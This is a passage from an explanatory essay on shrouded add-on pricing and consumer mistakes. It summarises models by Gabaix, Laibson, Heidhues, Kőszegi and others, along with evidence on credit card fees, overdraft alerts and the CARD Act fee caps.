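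Even when the condition holds, hiding may not be the only stable outcome. If more than two thirds of the naive guests in the example would take in an advertisement about extras, every hotel advertising is also an equilibrium. A hotel that went back to hiding would gain nothing, because its rivals would already have taught most of the guests. However, Heidhues and Kőszegi report that in a closely related model, even a tiny cost of educating buyers removes this equilibrium, since no firm gains by teaching people whom its rivals have already taught.

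The degree of competition doesn't affect the condition. If hotels had enough market power to earn 15 per guest, the room would sell for 85 instead of 70, and the threshold would still be 20 percent. Gabaix and Laibson find that when revealing a price costs money, hiding it is more common in less competitive markets. Their model is therefore good evidence that competition can fail to remove exploitation, but it doesn't support the stronger idea that more competition means more exploitation.

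### Teaching some of the guests

If hotels won't teach their guests, a government or a consumer group could. This would benefit the guests who learn, but might not benefit the others. *Add-on Pricing, Naive Consumers, and the Hidden Welfare Costs of Education* (Kosfeld and Schüwer, 2011) adds to Gabaix and Laibson's model a regulator who educates some of the naive customers before firms set their prices.

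Suppose a campaign reaches a third of the naive guests, so the naive share falls from 60 to 40 percent. This is still above the 20 percent threshold, so hotels keep hiding the price of extras. But they sell fewer extras and have to raise the room price to 80. A larger campaign could push the naive share below 20 percent, and hotels would then advertise the price of extras.

| Naive guests | Room price | Price of extras | Naive guest pays | Sophisticated guest bears | Waste per 100 guests |
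|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 50, hidden | 120 | 80 | 400 |
| 40% | 80 | 50, hidden | 130 | 90 | 600 |
| 10% | 90 | 10, advertised | 100 | 100 | 0 |

In the smaller campaign, the 20 guests who learn save 30 each, because their costs fall from 120 to 90. The other 80 lose 10 each, including the 40 who are still naive and were already paying the most. Gains total 600 and losses total 800. The net loss of 200 is the trouble the newly educated guests take to avoid the extras.

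The larger campaign helps even the guests it doesn't reach, since they pay 100 instead of 120. Guests who were sophisticated all along lose, because nobody subsidises their rooms any more. Sarver relays the point, from a survey by Kőszegi, that no one believes they are naive, so everyone believes they benefit from the arrangement. This may help explain why such subsidies attract little protest.

Kosfeld and Schüwer doubt that most campaigns would be large enough. They cite an investment experiment in which more than 80 percent of participants failed to take fees into account even when they were clear and prominent. In a later version about banks, *Add-on Pricing in Retail Financial Markets and the Fallacies of Consumer Education* (2017), they find that education is less likely to make firms disclose everything than to make them treat the two groups differently. For example, a bank might advertise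 a cheap index fund only to customers with a finance degree and sell expensive funds to everyone else.

These results are a poor argument for leaving people ignorant. Heidhues and Kőszegi see such side effects as a reason to add other measures, and a cap on the price of extras is an obvious one. If a regulator limited the charge to 15 in the example, the threshold would rise to 67 percent. With 60 percent of guests naive, hotels would then do better to advertise extras at 10 and charge 90 for the room. The cap could be well above what the extras cost and still stop hotels from hiding their prices.

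Gabaix and Laibson mention a rule in Singapore that let hotels add no more than 30 Singapore cents to the cost of an international phone call, but they think controls on markups often do more harm than good. They also doubt that compulsory disclosure is easy to design. A printer's ink costs can be summarized as a cost per page, but a bank account comes with thousands of possible services and fees.

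### Where the model applies

In this model, hotels can keep hiding the charge for extras because informed guests can avoid it at little cost. That makes the subsidised room a good deal for anyone who learns about the charge, so an extra that is easier to avoid is, oddly, also easier to hide. If avoiding the extras cost guests 40 instead of 10, the threshold would be 80 percent and hotels with 60 percent naive guests would advertise.

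Hotels may also hide charges that guests can't avoid, such as a compulsory resort fee. But every guest then pays the same total, so no guest subsidises another or wastes effort trying to avoid the charge.

The basic model also leaves out learning, which Gabaix and Laibson add in an extension where guests face the same choice several times after picking a hotel. For a five-night stay with a separate decision about parking each night, the naive share that guarantees a hidden-price equilibrium rises from 20 to 50 percent if naive guests pay for two nights before they catch on. If they catch on after one night, it rises to 100 percent, which no market can exceed. Fast learning can therefore undermine hiding, at least for a particular charge. Gabaix and Laibson expect firms to hide many new fees at first and lower them as customers learn. But new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and firms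 invent new fees.

The model also favours the honest firm by assuming that a guest who hears about parking charges from one hotel will then consider them at every hotel. Real guests might only associate the charges with the hotel that mentioned them, so the warning could hurt that hotel. A warning may also shrink the whole market. Some people who buy a $50 printer would buy no printer if they knew what the ink would cost, so a manufacturer that publicised the cost could lose them as customers.

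It is less certain how well the model describes actual printer buyers. Gabaix and Laibson cite a survey in which only 3 percent of owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought their machine, and they treat such surveys as a measure of how many buyers are sophisticated. This measure probably overstates how many are naive, because sophisticated buyers in the model don't see the hidden price either and just expect it to be high. Someone who couldn't have quoted a cost per page might still have known that ink was expensive and planned to print long documents at the office.

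Economists can explain expensive extras without assuming that buyers are naive. For instance, a firm may use extras to charge more to customers who are willing to pay more. Gabaix and Laibson's best answer is that these accounts don't explain why a company would deliberately hide a price it could show for free. Ian Ayres and Barry Nalebuff suggest that some firms are shortsighted and would earn more by charging fair prices for extras and building a good reputation. If they are right, some of these tricks persist because managers make mistakes, and a better-run rival could profit by dropping them.

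The model doesn't include appetite, so it doesn't cover a guest who reads the minibar prices and eats the chocolate anyway. A guest who books the room expecting to leave the minibar alone is closer to the model. Gabaix and Laibson point to work by Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier, which finds that in such cases people who don't recognise their self-control problems similarly subsidise people who do. To avoid the charge, the guest has to foresee giving in and take a precaution, such as asking the hotel to empty the minibar before they arrive.

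## When competition protects mistaken buyers in theory

In Gabaix and Laibson's hotel market, competition leaves hidden charges in place but returns the money to guests as a group through cheaper rooms. Some economists have proved that competition protects even buyers with inconsistent preferences from losing money. Others have described competitive markets in which sellers keep the gains, or in which buyers get the money back and still end up worse off. The results differ mainly because economists make different assumptions about whether rivals can keep cutting the price that buyers look at.

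Laibson's 2018 lecture *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* uses the example of an apple to introduce the optimistic view. Someone who thinks that eating an apple will save their life might value it at $10 million. In a competitive market they pay the same price as everyone else, so the mistake costs them nothing. If they think that only one farm's apples will save them, that farm has a monopoly and can charge them more because of the mistake.

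### Money pumps

A money pump, or Dutch book, is a series of trades that a person accepts one by one, ending up with less than they started with. Laibson gives the example of a naive consumer who has 3 units to consume on day one, 2 on day two and 1 on day three. The benefit of each day's consumption is its logarithm, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Each day, the consumer gives every later day half as much weight as the current day.

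On day one, the consumer cares equally about days two and three and wants to even them out. A monopolist offers 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46, which is less in total but just good enough to accept. On day two, the consumer wants more right away, so the monopolist offers 1.84 and 0.92 in exchange for the remaining 1.46 and 1.46. The consumer gets less on every day, and the monopolist gains about a third of a unit.

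| Consumption on days one, two and three | Monopolist | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

Competing traders have to offer better prices, so the consumer swaps back and forth without losing anything. Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove a general version of this result in *Safety in Markets*. In competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly shrinks what they have, however wrong they are about their own future behaviour. Roughly, this is because goods traded at market prices have equal value, so a consumer who spends everything can't end up with less of everything.

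Selden and Wei (2015) point out in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* that the theorem assumes fixed prices that everyone knows, which rules out hidden charges. It also assumes that the benefit of one day's consumption doesn't depend on another day's, and Laibson and Yariv themselves construct a money pump for a case where it does. Addictions plausibly break this assumption, since drinking today can change the appetite for drinking tomorrow.

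Trading costs can also leave naive consumers worse off. If each trade in the example cost 0.1 units, the naive consumer would pay 0.2 to end up back where they started. A consumer who foresaw the second trade wouldn't make the first. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, likewise concludes that when trading is costly, money pumps are plausible only for people with wrong beliefs about their own future behaviour.

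Even where the theorem holds, a competitive market can leave consumers worse off than having no market. Suppose the consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units over the three days. In Laibson's competitive market, they again end up with 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, but they are worse off as judged on any of the three days. Even on day one, the extra half unit is worth less to them than the half unit they lose on day three. No seller profits from this loss, so it isn't exploitation.

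### When the visible price can't fall any further

*Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) models a market where the upfront price can't fall below a floor. Naive buyers look only at the upfront price, and unlike Gabaix and Laibson's hotel guests, no buyer can avoid the hidden charge. Any firm can reveal every firm's charges to all buyers for free. This assumption is unrealistically favorable to honest firms, but it rules out the cost of informing buyers as the reason the charges stay hidden.

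If all the firms hide their charges, they cut the upfront price until it reaches the floor and then share the buyers. A firm with a share s of the buyers prefers to stay silent when

s × (f + a − c) ≥ v − u − c

where f is the price floor, a is the largest possible hidden charge, c is the cost of the product, v is its value to a buyer and u is what a buyer gets by not buying. The left side is the firm's profit from hiding the charge. The right side is the most it could earn by revealing all the charges and winning the whole market.

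Suppose the floor is 10, the hidden charge is 20, the product costs 15, and not buying is worth nothing. A firm earns 15 on each sale, so each of five equal firms earns 3 per buyer in the market. If the product is worth 25, a firm that reveals the charge could earn up to 10 per buyer instead of 3, so the charge doesn't stay hidden. Competition then pushes the total price down to 15. If the product is worth only 14, informed buyers won't pay enough to cover its cost, so no firm gains by informing them and buyers keep paying 30.

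More competition can protect buyers only if the product is worth more than its cost. With two equal firms, a firm profits from revealing the charges only if the product is worth more than 22.50. This threshold falls to 18 with five firms and to 15.30 with fifty. It never falls below the cost of 15, so a product worth less than that can be sold deceptively however many firms enter the market.

Sophisticated buyers, who understand the charges, can help naive buyers in the same cases. Suppose the product is worth 17 and revealing the charges would earn a firm 2 per buyer. With five firms and only naive buyers, hiding the charges earns 3. If half the buyers are sophisticated, they stay away and hiding earns only 1.50, so some firm will reveal the charges. But if the product is worth 14, even a large majority of sophisticated buyers won't help the naive ones.

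A better product can make the deception more stable. In the example, firms would reveal the charges on a product worth 25. That changes if a rival product is also worth 25, costs only 13 to make and has no hidden charges. Competition pushes the rival's price down to 13, and sophisticated buyers choose it. Naive buyers still prefer the first product because its price appears to be 10. No firm tells them the truth, because they would then switch to the better product, on which no firm makes a profit.

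A little market power among sellers of the better product can therefore help mistaken buyers. If one firm could make the better product for 11 instead of 13, it would earn 2 on every buyer who switched. Heidhues and colleagues find that such a firm will reveal the charges if its margin on the better product is larger than its share of the profit from deception. A firm that sold only the better product would reveal them, but one that also earned 3 per buyer from the deceptive product would not.

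This model doesn't subtract the costs of entry and advertising from firms' profits. With free entry, new firms may keep entering until these costs use up the profit. That would look like Akerlof and Shiller's phishing equilibrium, but buyers wouldn't get their money back.

### Why there might be a floor

If the upfront price in the example could fall freely, competing firms would cut it to minus 5. They would pay each buyer 5 to take the product and charge 20 later, so the total price would equal the cost of 15. But people who don't want the product would take the money too.

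The same three economists study this problem in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*. They use the term "arbitrageurs" for people who take such offers and dodge the later charges. If this takes effort worth 2 to an arbitrageur, firms may stop cutting the price at minus 2, because a lower price would attract arbitrageurs, on whom firms only lose money. Competition then leaves firms with a profit of 3 on each naive buyer. In some markets, such as mutual funds, the law sets the price floor instead.

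Heidhues and colleagues cite German banks that earned an average of €2,560 per customer per year from securities transactions. Even if each customer cost a generous €1,500 to serve and stayed for only a year, a bank would have to pay each new customer more than €1,000 to compete away the profit. Many people would open an account just for the payment. Hotels don't have this problem because extras are small compared with the cost of a room, so the room price stays well above zero. Las Vegas casinos are in between. Their cheap flights and rooms attract holidaymakers who don't gamble, but gamblers can be profitable enough for the casinos to break even.

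Regulation can also save buyers more when the upfront price has a floor. If a regulator cut the maximum hidden charge in the first example from 20 to 17, buyers would pay 27 instead of 30, as long as firms kept hiding the charge. Without a floor, firms would raise the upfront price by 3, and buyers as a group would save nothing. The common objection that firms pass on the cost of consumer protection is therefore much weaker when the upfront price is already at its floor. Unusually high profits are one sign of such a market.

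### Getting the money back isn't always enough

People who work in competition policy often argue that vigorous competition is the best consumer protection. Heidhues and colleagues call this the "safety-in-markets" argument and think it greatly overstates the benefits of competition. Even without a floor, buyers can lose by buying something they shouldn't. In the example, they would pay a total of 15 for a product worth 14, and the market would exist only because they misjudged the price.

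Their other objection comes from Heidhues and Kőszegi's work on loans, where competition drives profits to zero and borrowers understand every term but mispredict how they will behave later. An example in Gottlieb and Zhang's *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (2021) shows how a contract can exploit this mistake. The example is easier to follow with its numbers multiplied by 81.

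A naive consumer has an income of 81 to spread over three days. The consumer values each day's spending at its square root and, on any given day, gives later days half weight. A firm offers 24 on day one and a choice on day two between nothing that day with 150 on day three, and 24 that day with 7 on day three. On day one, the consumer expects to wait for the 150, but on day two they take the 24, and the firm keeps the remaining 26 of their income.

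Competition would force firms to give back the 26. In the example, the contract that leaves the firm no profit gives the consumer 36 on day one. The consumer then chooses between receiving nothing on day two and 225 on day three, or 36 on day two and 9 on day three. They again fail to wait. They receive their full income of 81, but have 9 left for the last day instead of the 27 an even split would have left.

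This kind of bait also works on people who are nearly realistic about themselves. On day two, the consumer values the two options equally, so anyone who overestimates their own patience even slightly will expect to get the 225. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's loan model, borrowers therefore underestimate what the loan will cost and borrow too much. Heidhues and colleagues suggest banning large penalties for small delays in repayment, so that a small misjudgement would cost borrowers little.

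Gottlieb and Zhang are more optimistic about long contracts. In their model, the harm from present bias fades as the contract gets longer. The consumer keeps postponing the day when they must cut back, so spending is smooth until the last period, which matters less the longer the contract is. But the harm doesn't fade if consumers can sign contracts with several firms at once, as they can with credit cards, or if firms don't know how present-biased each consumer is.

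These results depend on how economists model the consumer. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, report that in work by Citanna and Siconolfi, where people are unsure how much self-control they will have, the inefficiency need not fade in long contracts. In their own model, people's patience varies at random from one period to the next. Even consumers who predict their own patience correctly get similar contracts, with worse terms for those who turn out to be impatient. A regulator with no better information than the firms can't make these consumers better off. A harsh penalty for late repayment is therefore weak evidence of exploitation unless other evidence shows that borrowers didn't expect to pay it.

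### Easier shopping and warier buyers

Competition can also increase when buyers can compare sellers more easily. Gamp and Krähmer (2018), in *Deception and Competition in Search Markets*, find that easier comparison can drive out honest firms. In their model, firms sell either a good product or a worse one that is cheaper to make and has hidden flaws. Sophisticated buyers search for a good product at a good price, while naive buyers can only compare prices.

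As a rough illustration, suppose that honest and deceptive firms both charge 14, and that the honest firm's product costs 10 to make and the deceptive firm's costs 6. An honest firm sells to 100 buyers, some naive and some not, and earns 400. A deceptive firm sells only to 40 naive buyers and earns 320. If easier searching pushes the price down to 11, the honest firm earns 100 and the deceptive firm earns 200. In the full model, the share of honest firms falls to zero as the cost of searching approaches zero. At higher search costs, easier searching can raise or lower that share, because the gap between the two firms' margins also narrows.

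Gamp and Krähmer note a similar pattern in the online market for computer memory. When buyers got better at searching for low prices, sellers began to bundle low-quality goods with poor terms, such as no warranty and a 20 percent restocking fee. In their model, minimum quality standards help consumers, and even a price floor can help because it keeps honest firms in business. Honest firms also have reason to expose deceptive ones if they can advertise to the whole market, since informed buyers no longer get a subsidy from staying with the deceptive firm. If they can inform only the customers who visit their shop, they gain nothing by doing so.

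Most of these models treat the number of naive buyers as fixed. In *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation*, Balzer and Young (2026) let buyers put effort into understanding their own mistakes, which they do when the stakes are high enough. A monopolist then has a reason to limit how harsh its contract is, because a harsher one makes more customers wary. A competing firm that did the same would lose its naive customers to a rival whose contract looks more attractive.

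Competition can therefore make exploitation worse than under a monopoly, the reverse of Laibson's example. It also transfers profits to buyers, so they may still gain overall, but Balzer and Young show that the burden of the extra effort buyers make to protect themselves can outweigh what they get back. In such cases, this effort reduces the number of naive buyers, which an observer might mistake for the market educating its customers.

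Buyers can also be suspicious of hidden charges, but not suspicious enough. *Competitive Markets with Imperfectly Discerning Consumers* (Antler and Spiegler, 2024) models buyers who try to work out the hidden charge from the upfront price but overlook some of what affects it. Suppose a product is worth 20 and costs 15, and the most a firm can hide is 11 in strict years and 20 in lax years, which are equally common. If all buyers understood this, the model implies an upfront price of 5 in lax years and an average hidden charge of 15, for a total of 20.

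Suppose there are also many buyers who know only the long-run average of the hidden charge. In lax years they outbid the others because they expect a charge of 9. The upfront price rises to 11, which attracts firms that are less skilled at hiding charges, and the average hidden charge falls to 12. The buyers then pay 23 on average for something worth 20. The market creates more value because more firms sell a worthwhile product, but it does so at the mistaken buyers' expense. A fall in hidden charges therefore doesn't prove that competition is protecting them.

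### The conditions for protection

Across these models, competition is most likely to protect mistaken buyers when the following conditions hold:

- The upfront price can fall far enough to return everything that firms earn from hidden charges. This stops sellers as a group from keeping the money, but naive buyers may still subsidise sophisticated ones.
- The product is worth more than it costs to make, and informed buyers wouldn't all leave for something better. Otherwise, firms have little reason to inform them.
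- An honest firm can reach its rivals' customers and make a profit on the ones it wins over.
- Buyers misjudge only how the price is divided up, and would otherwise buy the same amount at the same time. If the mistake changes what they buy, borrow or save, a refund doesn't undo the harm.
- Buyers don't have to spend much time or effort protecting themselves.

The first and third conditions mostly concern prices that buyers don't see. For someone who gives in to an urge, competition may only lower the product's price. That helps buyers who are glad to have the product, but it further tempts those who aren't.

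## Credit card and overdraft fees

Gabaix and Laibson expected customers to learn about hidden fees by paying them, and showed that fast enough learning could stop firms from hiding a charge. Credit cards are a good place to look for such learning because the bill comes every month and lists the fee, and customers can often avoid the fee just by paying on time. Customers who don't learn under these conditions are unlikely to learn about a hotel charge they pay once a year.

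### Learning by paying

*Learning in the Credit Card Market* (Agarwal, Driscoll, Gabaix and Laibson, 2013) followed about 128,000 accounts at a large US bank from 2002 to 2004, using some four million monthly statements. The bank charged $30 or $35 for a late payment, the same for going over the credit limit, and 3 percent (at least $5) for withdrawing cash on the card (a cash advance).

New customers paid about $14 a month in these fees, and their payments fell by about 75 percent over the first four years. The table gives the estimated share of accounts that paid each fee in a given month, holding card use and other factors constant.

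| Fee | New account | After one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash advance | 42% | 27% | 8% |
| Late payment | 27% | 19% | 7% |
| Over the limit | 11% | 5% | 1% |

Paying a fee makes customers more careful. Those who had paid a late fee the month before were 40 percent less likely than average to pay another. But the effect weakens steadily and is almost gone after a year. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that each month customers lose 10 to 20 percent of what they learned from a fee, and compare them to a driver who slows down for a few weeks after a speeding ticket. At those rates, 7 to 28 percent of the learning remains after a year.

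Customers with higher incomes learned to avoid fees more than twice as fast as those with lower incomes. They also remembered the lesson longer. The effect of paying a fee on their behavior took nearly six months to fade by half, compared with a little over two months for lower-income customers. Every group eventually cut its fees by roughly 70 percent, but poorer customers took longer to do so.

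Customers also learn little about other fees from paying one. Paying one kind of fee reduced the chance of paying a different kind the next month by only 4 to 10 percent, so a bank that adds a new fee can expect most customers to learn about it from scratch. The bank also keeps gaining inexperienced customers, since about half the accounts in the sample were less than two years old.

Fees might fall for reasons other than learning. People might open a card when they are short of money, or stop using it after a fee. But the researchers found that credit scores hardly changed with account age and that customers who had paid fees kept using their cards. They also found that people who had just paid a late fee were especially likely to make their next payment more than two weeks early. Still, they couldn't observe what customers knew, and they call their results "suggestive correlations".

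### Automatic payment

*How Do Consumers Avoid Penalty Fees?* (Gathergood, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2019), a later study using British data, gives a different account of how people avoid late fees. It covered about 243,000 cards that five companies issued in 2013 and 2014. The share of cards with a late fee fell from 6 percent in the first month to 2.5 percent by the 23rd. Unlike the American data, the British data showed whether each customer paid by hand or had told the bank to pay automatically.

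The whole decline came from the roughly one fifth of customers who started out paying manually and later switched to automatic payment. Their chance of a late fee was about 18 percent a month at first and fell to almost nothing. Nearly two thirds of customers paid manually throughout, and their monthly chance of a late fee stayed at about 7 percent. For customers who had already paid one late fee and still didn't switch, it stayed at about 20 percent, or one fee every five months.

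The first version of the paper concluded that customers don't learn to avoid late fees. Referees objected that setting up automatic payment could itself count as learning, and the authors stopped using the word. The objection is fair, but the difference between automatic payment and remembering to pay matters. Customers only have to set up automatic payment once and can then forget about fees, whereas relying on memory means being careful every month, and Agarwal and colleagues found that this care fades.

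Memory may still help, even though the rate stayed steady among people who paid by hand. Gathergood and colleagues suggest that the kind of people who remembered to pay in the early 2000s may now choose automatic payment, which would leave the more forgetful customers paying by hand. Those customers don't seem to be short of money, since on average they repaid £260 a month, against £185 for those who switched, and used less of their credit limit. Customers who switched tended to live in areas with higher incomes and more education.

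British law requires every credit card to offer automatic payment, so competition doesn't explain why this protection against late fees is available. Card companies provide it free, but customers who use it may pay more interest. Most set the automatic payment to the minimum due, and after they switched, the average share of the balance they repaid fell from about 55 to 28 percent. The late fee was £12, which is also the cost of leaving an extra £60 unpaid for a year at 20 percent interest. The study doesn't show that automatic payment caused people to repay less, but a bank that loses late fees this way could earn the money back as interest.

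The British data also cast doubt on the idea that every fall in fees reflects learning. Cash advance fees fell over the first year in Britain too, but they were concentrated among riskier customers whose debts were rising, which suggests that these customers needed cash when they opened the card. They may have known exactly what a withdrawal cost and paid the 3 percent fee because they had no other source of cash.

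### Switching to a bigger plan

Learning to avoid a fee doesn't always save money. Ater and Landsman (2013), in *Do Customers Learn from Experience?*, followed 70,510 accounts at a commercial bank for 30 months, before and after the bank introduced new plans. Each plan had a fixed monthly price, an allowance, and an extra charge for exceeding it. Most customers chose a plan that wasn't the cheapest for them, preferring large allowances with high fixed prices.

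Customers who went over their allowance were more likely to switch to a plan with a larger allowance, and they paid more per month after switching. Customers who switched without having paid an extra charge ended up paying less. For example, a customer whose plan costs 10 a month and who pays an extra 8 every fourth month pays 12 a month on average. Moving to a plan that costs 15 and never charges extra would remove the surprise but raise their average monthly cost by 3.

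Ater and Landsman call this "overage aversion", meaning that people dislike an extra charge more than paying the same amount as part of a fixed price. In *Testing Alternative Learning Theories* (2018), a later study of 32,650 accounts, they again found that most people who switched paid higher fees afterwards. They argue that customers follow a simple rule of moving in whatever direction makes the last unpleasant event less likely.

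Whether the bank exploits these customers depends on what they value. If they care only about the total cost, they are making a mistake and the bank earns more from it. If they would gladly pay 3 a month not to worry about their allowance, they have bought a kind of insurance. We can't tell which is true from the payments alone. But the payments do show that a bank may not lose money when customers learn, because they can switch to a plan that earns the bank more.

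### Advertising a cheaper overdraft

An overdraft lets a customer spend more than the account holds. Yapi Kredi, one of the largest banks in Turkey, charged 60 percent annual interest on overdrafts, much more than credit cards typically charge. The first page customers saw online displayed the total of their own money and the available overdraft. To find the interest rate, they had to go through several more screens or call the bank.

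*Unshrouding* (Alan, Cemalcılar and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment run with the bank on 108,000 customers who had an overdraft facility but hadn't used it in the previous few months. From September to December 2012, the bank sent them randomly assigned text messages. Some offered to refund half the interest on any overdraft. Others reminded them that they had the facility, without mentioning its cost, and others promoted only debit cards or automatic bill payment.

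About 31 percent of the customers used their overdraft during the experiment. Those who were offered half-price interest were 1.2 percentage points less likely to do so than those who received the reminder, although a lower price normally raises demand. The reminder raised use by about 0.9 percentage points compared with messages that didn't mention overdrafts. The researchers' explanation is that people underestimate what overdrafts cost and seldom think about them, and that a discount on interest reminds them that there is interest to pay.

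The 1.2-point gap overstates how much the discount put people off, because most of it comes from the reminder. Subtracting one figure from the other suggests that the discount lowered use by only about 0.3 points compared with messages about other services, which could easily be chance. The discount also had no statistically significant effect on its own. The clear drop came when the same message promoted debit cards or automatic bill payment, both of which can trigger an overdraft. Even if the true effect was zero, it is odd that halving the price didn't increase use, and that was a bad result for the bank.

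A bank loses money by competing on overdraft prices if lower prices don't increase borrowing. For example, if 31 of every 100 customers borrow at full price and about 31 borrow the same amounts at half price, the bank loses half its overdraft interest. Advertising that an overdraft is available, without saying what it costs, brings in more borrowers at the full rate. This fits the shrouding model, in which firms earn more by hiding the price of an add-on.

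The experiment is weaker evidence about what a rival could do. It covered existing customers of one bank, and Alan and colleagues say that they can't test how banks compete for each other's customers. A new bank with no overdraft income to lose might still attract customers by warning them about 60 percent interest, which none of the experiment's messages mentioned. It would have to keep repeating the warning, because a single message had no measurable effect and the effects of repeated ones lost statistical significance about two months after the campaign. The old bank could also reply with cheerful reminders that its overdraft is available when needed.

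### Reminders that arrive in time

Drawing consumers' attention to overdrafts can reduce the fees they pay, even without giving them new information about their own accounts. Stango and Zinman (2011), in *Limited and Varying Consumer Attention*, used records from a US market research panel whose members sometimes answered surveys about household finance. Panel members didn't know a survey's topic before they agreed to take it. In months when the survey included questions about overdrafts, respondents were 3.7 percentage points less likely to pay an overdraft fee, on a base of 30 percent.

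Each extra survey on the subject lowered the chance of a fee by a further 1.7 percentage points for up to two years, much longer than the effect of the Turkish messages lasted. The effects were strong among people with less education and not statistically significant among those with more. Members avoided fees by using their debit cards less and cancelling automatic withdrawals, and there was little sign that they kept more money in their accounts.

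British regulators tried twice to make customers pay more attention to overdraft fees, and failed both times. From 2008, major banks sent customers a yearly summary of their overdraft fees, but the summaries had no effect. From 2012, banks had to offer text alerts to anyone who asked, but fewer than 10 percent of customers signed up. The next idea was to enrol everyone in the alerts and let them opt out.

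Grubb, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Sending out an SMS*, tested overdraft alerts in randomised trials at major UK banks. A later article with the same title, by Grubb, Nieboer and colleagues (2025), reports that the trials covered 1.1 million customers at two banks. The most useful alerts told customers that they had just gone into overdraft or that a payment was about to fail. Customers could still avoid the charge by adding money before the end of the day.

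Fewer than 10 percent of customers opted out of the alerts. The alerts cut charges for unarranged overdrafts (those beyond any limit agreed with the bank) and failed payments by 17 to 19 percent, and charges for arranged overdrafts by 4 to 8 percent. Nationwide, that would save customers £170 million to £240 million a year. About a quarter of alerts led the customer to move money into the account, £465 on average, while spending fell by only about £4 per alert. Most of the savings therefore came from people who already had the money elsewhere, which is good evidence that their overdrafts were mistakes by their own standard.

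A lot of avoidable cost remained. Customers paid about £2.6 billion in these charges in 2017, so the alerts would remove 7 to 9 percent of them. The regulator had estimated that people could have avoided more than half of their days in overdraft by using savings or a cheaper credit card. Grubb and colleagues find that alerts achieved less than half of the potential savings. If half the days in each kind of overdraft were avoidable, the alerts eliminated 30 to 42 percent of the avoidable days in unarranged overdrafts and 8 to 18 percent in arranged ones.

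People who overdrew often were the hardest to help. In an earlier report on the trials, Caflisch, Grubb and colleagues found that people who rarely paid charges could avoid up to half of them, while heavy users still paid most of theirs. More than half of all overdraft charges came from 5 percent of customers, many of them financially vulnerable. The later analysis found that frequent users and people on low incomes also benefited, but customers without savings have no money to transfer when they receive an alert.

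The regulator made the alerts compulsory for all overdrafts at large banks in 2019. From 2020 it also required banks to charge a simple interest rate for overdrafts instead of a mixture of daily, monthly and per-payment fees. Some of the old charges had amounted to more than 10 percent a day. By 2023 the six largest banks all charged less than 40 percent a year. Grubb and colleagues attribute the fall to easier comparison and competition, although before-and-after data can't separate their effects from those of other changes.

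They also point out that in May 2025 Santander stopped sending five kinds of alert that the rules didn't require, including low-balance warnings. They see this as a sign that customers can't rely on banks to send alerts voluntarily. This is modest evidence, because their own trials found no statistically significant extra saving from early warnings.

### Whether capped fees come back

Critics of fee limits expect banks to recover the money through other charges. Suppose a card costs a bank 100 a year per customer, and the bank breaks even by earning 80 in interest and 20 in fees. If a regulator cuts the fees to 5, the bank has to earn 95 in interest or lose money. A profitable bank would also make up the lost fees if its customers noticed every charge, because they would care only about the total and the bank could choose how to divide it. A cap lowers the total only when the bank is making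 a profit and some customers overlook the fee.

The US CARD Act of 2009 offers a large test. Among other things, it stopped card companies from charging for spending over the credit limit unless the customer had agreed to such fees in advance. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) used data from the eight largest US banks on 160 million accounts between 2008 and 2012. It compared ordinary cards with small-business cards, which the Act didn't cover and whose fees and interest had previously moved in parallel with those on ordinary cards.

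Fees fell by 1.6 percent of the amount borrowed, or $11.9 billion a year nationwide. Customers with low credit scores saved about $58 per account each year, and the rest saved about $8. The researchers' best estimate is that banks recovered none of the lost fees through higher interest charges, and they can rule out a recovery of more than 61 percent with 95 percent confidence. Even at that limit, customers would have kept about $4.6 billion a year.

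The Act also required banks to print on each statement how much customers would save by paying off their balance in three years. This raised the share of accounts paying at that rate by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3 percent, and saved customers an estimated $57 million a year in interest at most, about 0.5 percent of what the fee limits saved.

The study has only two years of data after the limits took effect, too few to show whether banks eventually left the market or changed their long-term offers. But at least in the short run, its results contradict the rule that capped fees always reappear elsewhere. When Turkey's central bank announced a limit on overdraft interest in 2013, bank shares fell by 1.4 percent, and those of the bank most dependent on overdrafts fell by 2.1 percent. This suggests that investors did not expect banks to recover the money through other charges.

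Firms have partly offset other caps. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech, who found that US banks made up about 30 percent of the revenue they lost to a limit on debit card fees. One forecast is that mobile phone companies could recover almost all of their lost revenue. US carriers agreed to warn customers who were about to exceed their allowance, to prevent "bill shock". Grubb and Osborne (2015), in *Cellular Service Demand*, estimated that such alerts would have left the average customer $33 a year worse off between 2002 and 2004.

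The loss comes from carriers changing their prices in response to the alerts. If prices had stayed the same, the alerts would have helped customers who underestimated how much their calling varied. But an early draft of *Cellular Service Demand* found that carriers would reprice until the alerts had almost no effect on their profits. In a University of Toronto press release, *Cell phone 'bill shock' warnings can leave consumers worse off* (2015), Osborne explains that fixed prices would go up and free minutes would go down, while some charges for extra minutes would fall. Some customers would also use their phones less or stop altogether.

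This prediction comes from a model of student phone bills, and other data give a different result. Jiang (2014) used a nationally representative sample covering all carriers and found that most people would lose from alerts, but heavy users would gain so much that consumers would benefit on average. The CARD Act study measured what banks actually charged, so its evidence that charges don't reappear is much stronger than either phone study's evidence that they do.

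The two markets may also really differ. In the model by Heidhues and colleagues, firms pass on the cost of a cap unless the visible price is already at its floor. Phone companies charged a monthly price well above zero and could change it in small steps, whereas many current accounts are already free. By that reasoning, British banks should have absorbed much of what the overdraft alerts cost them. Grubb and colleagues cite the CARD Act and are optimistic that the banks did, but their trials did not measure whether the banks raised other prices.

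## Subscriptions that renew automatically

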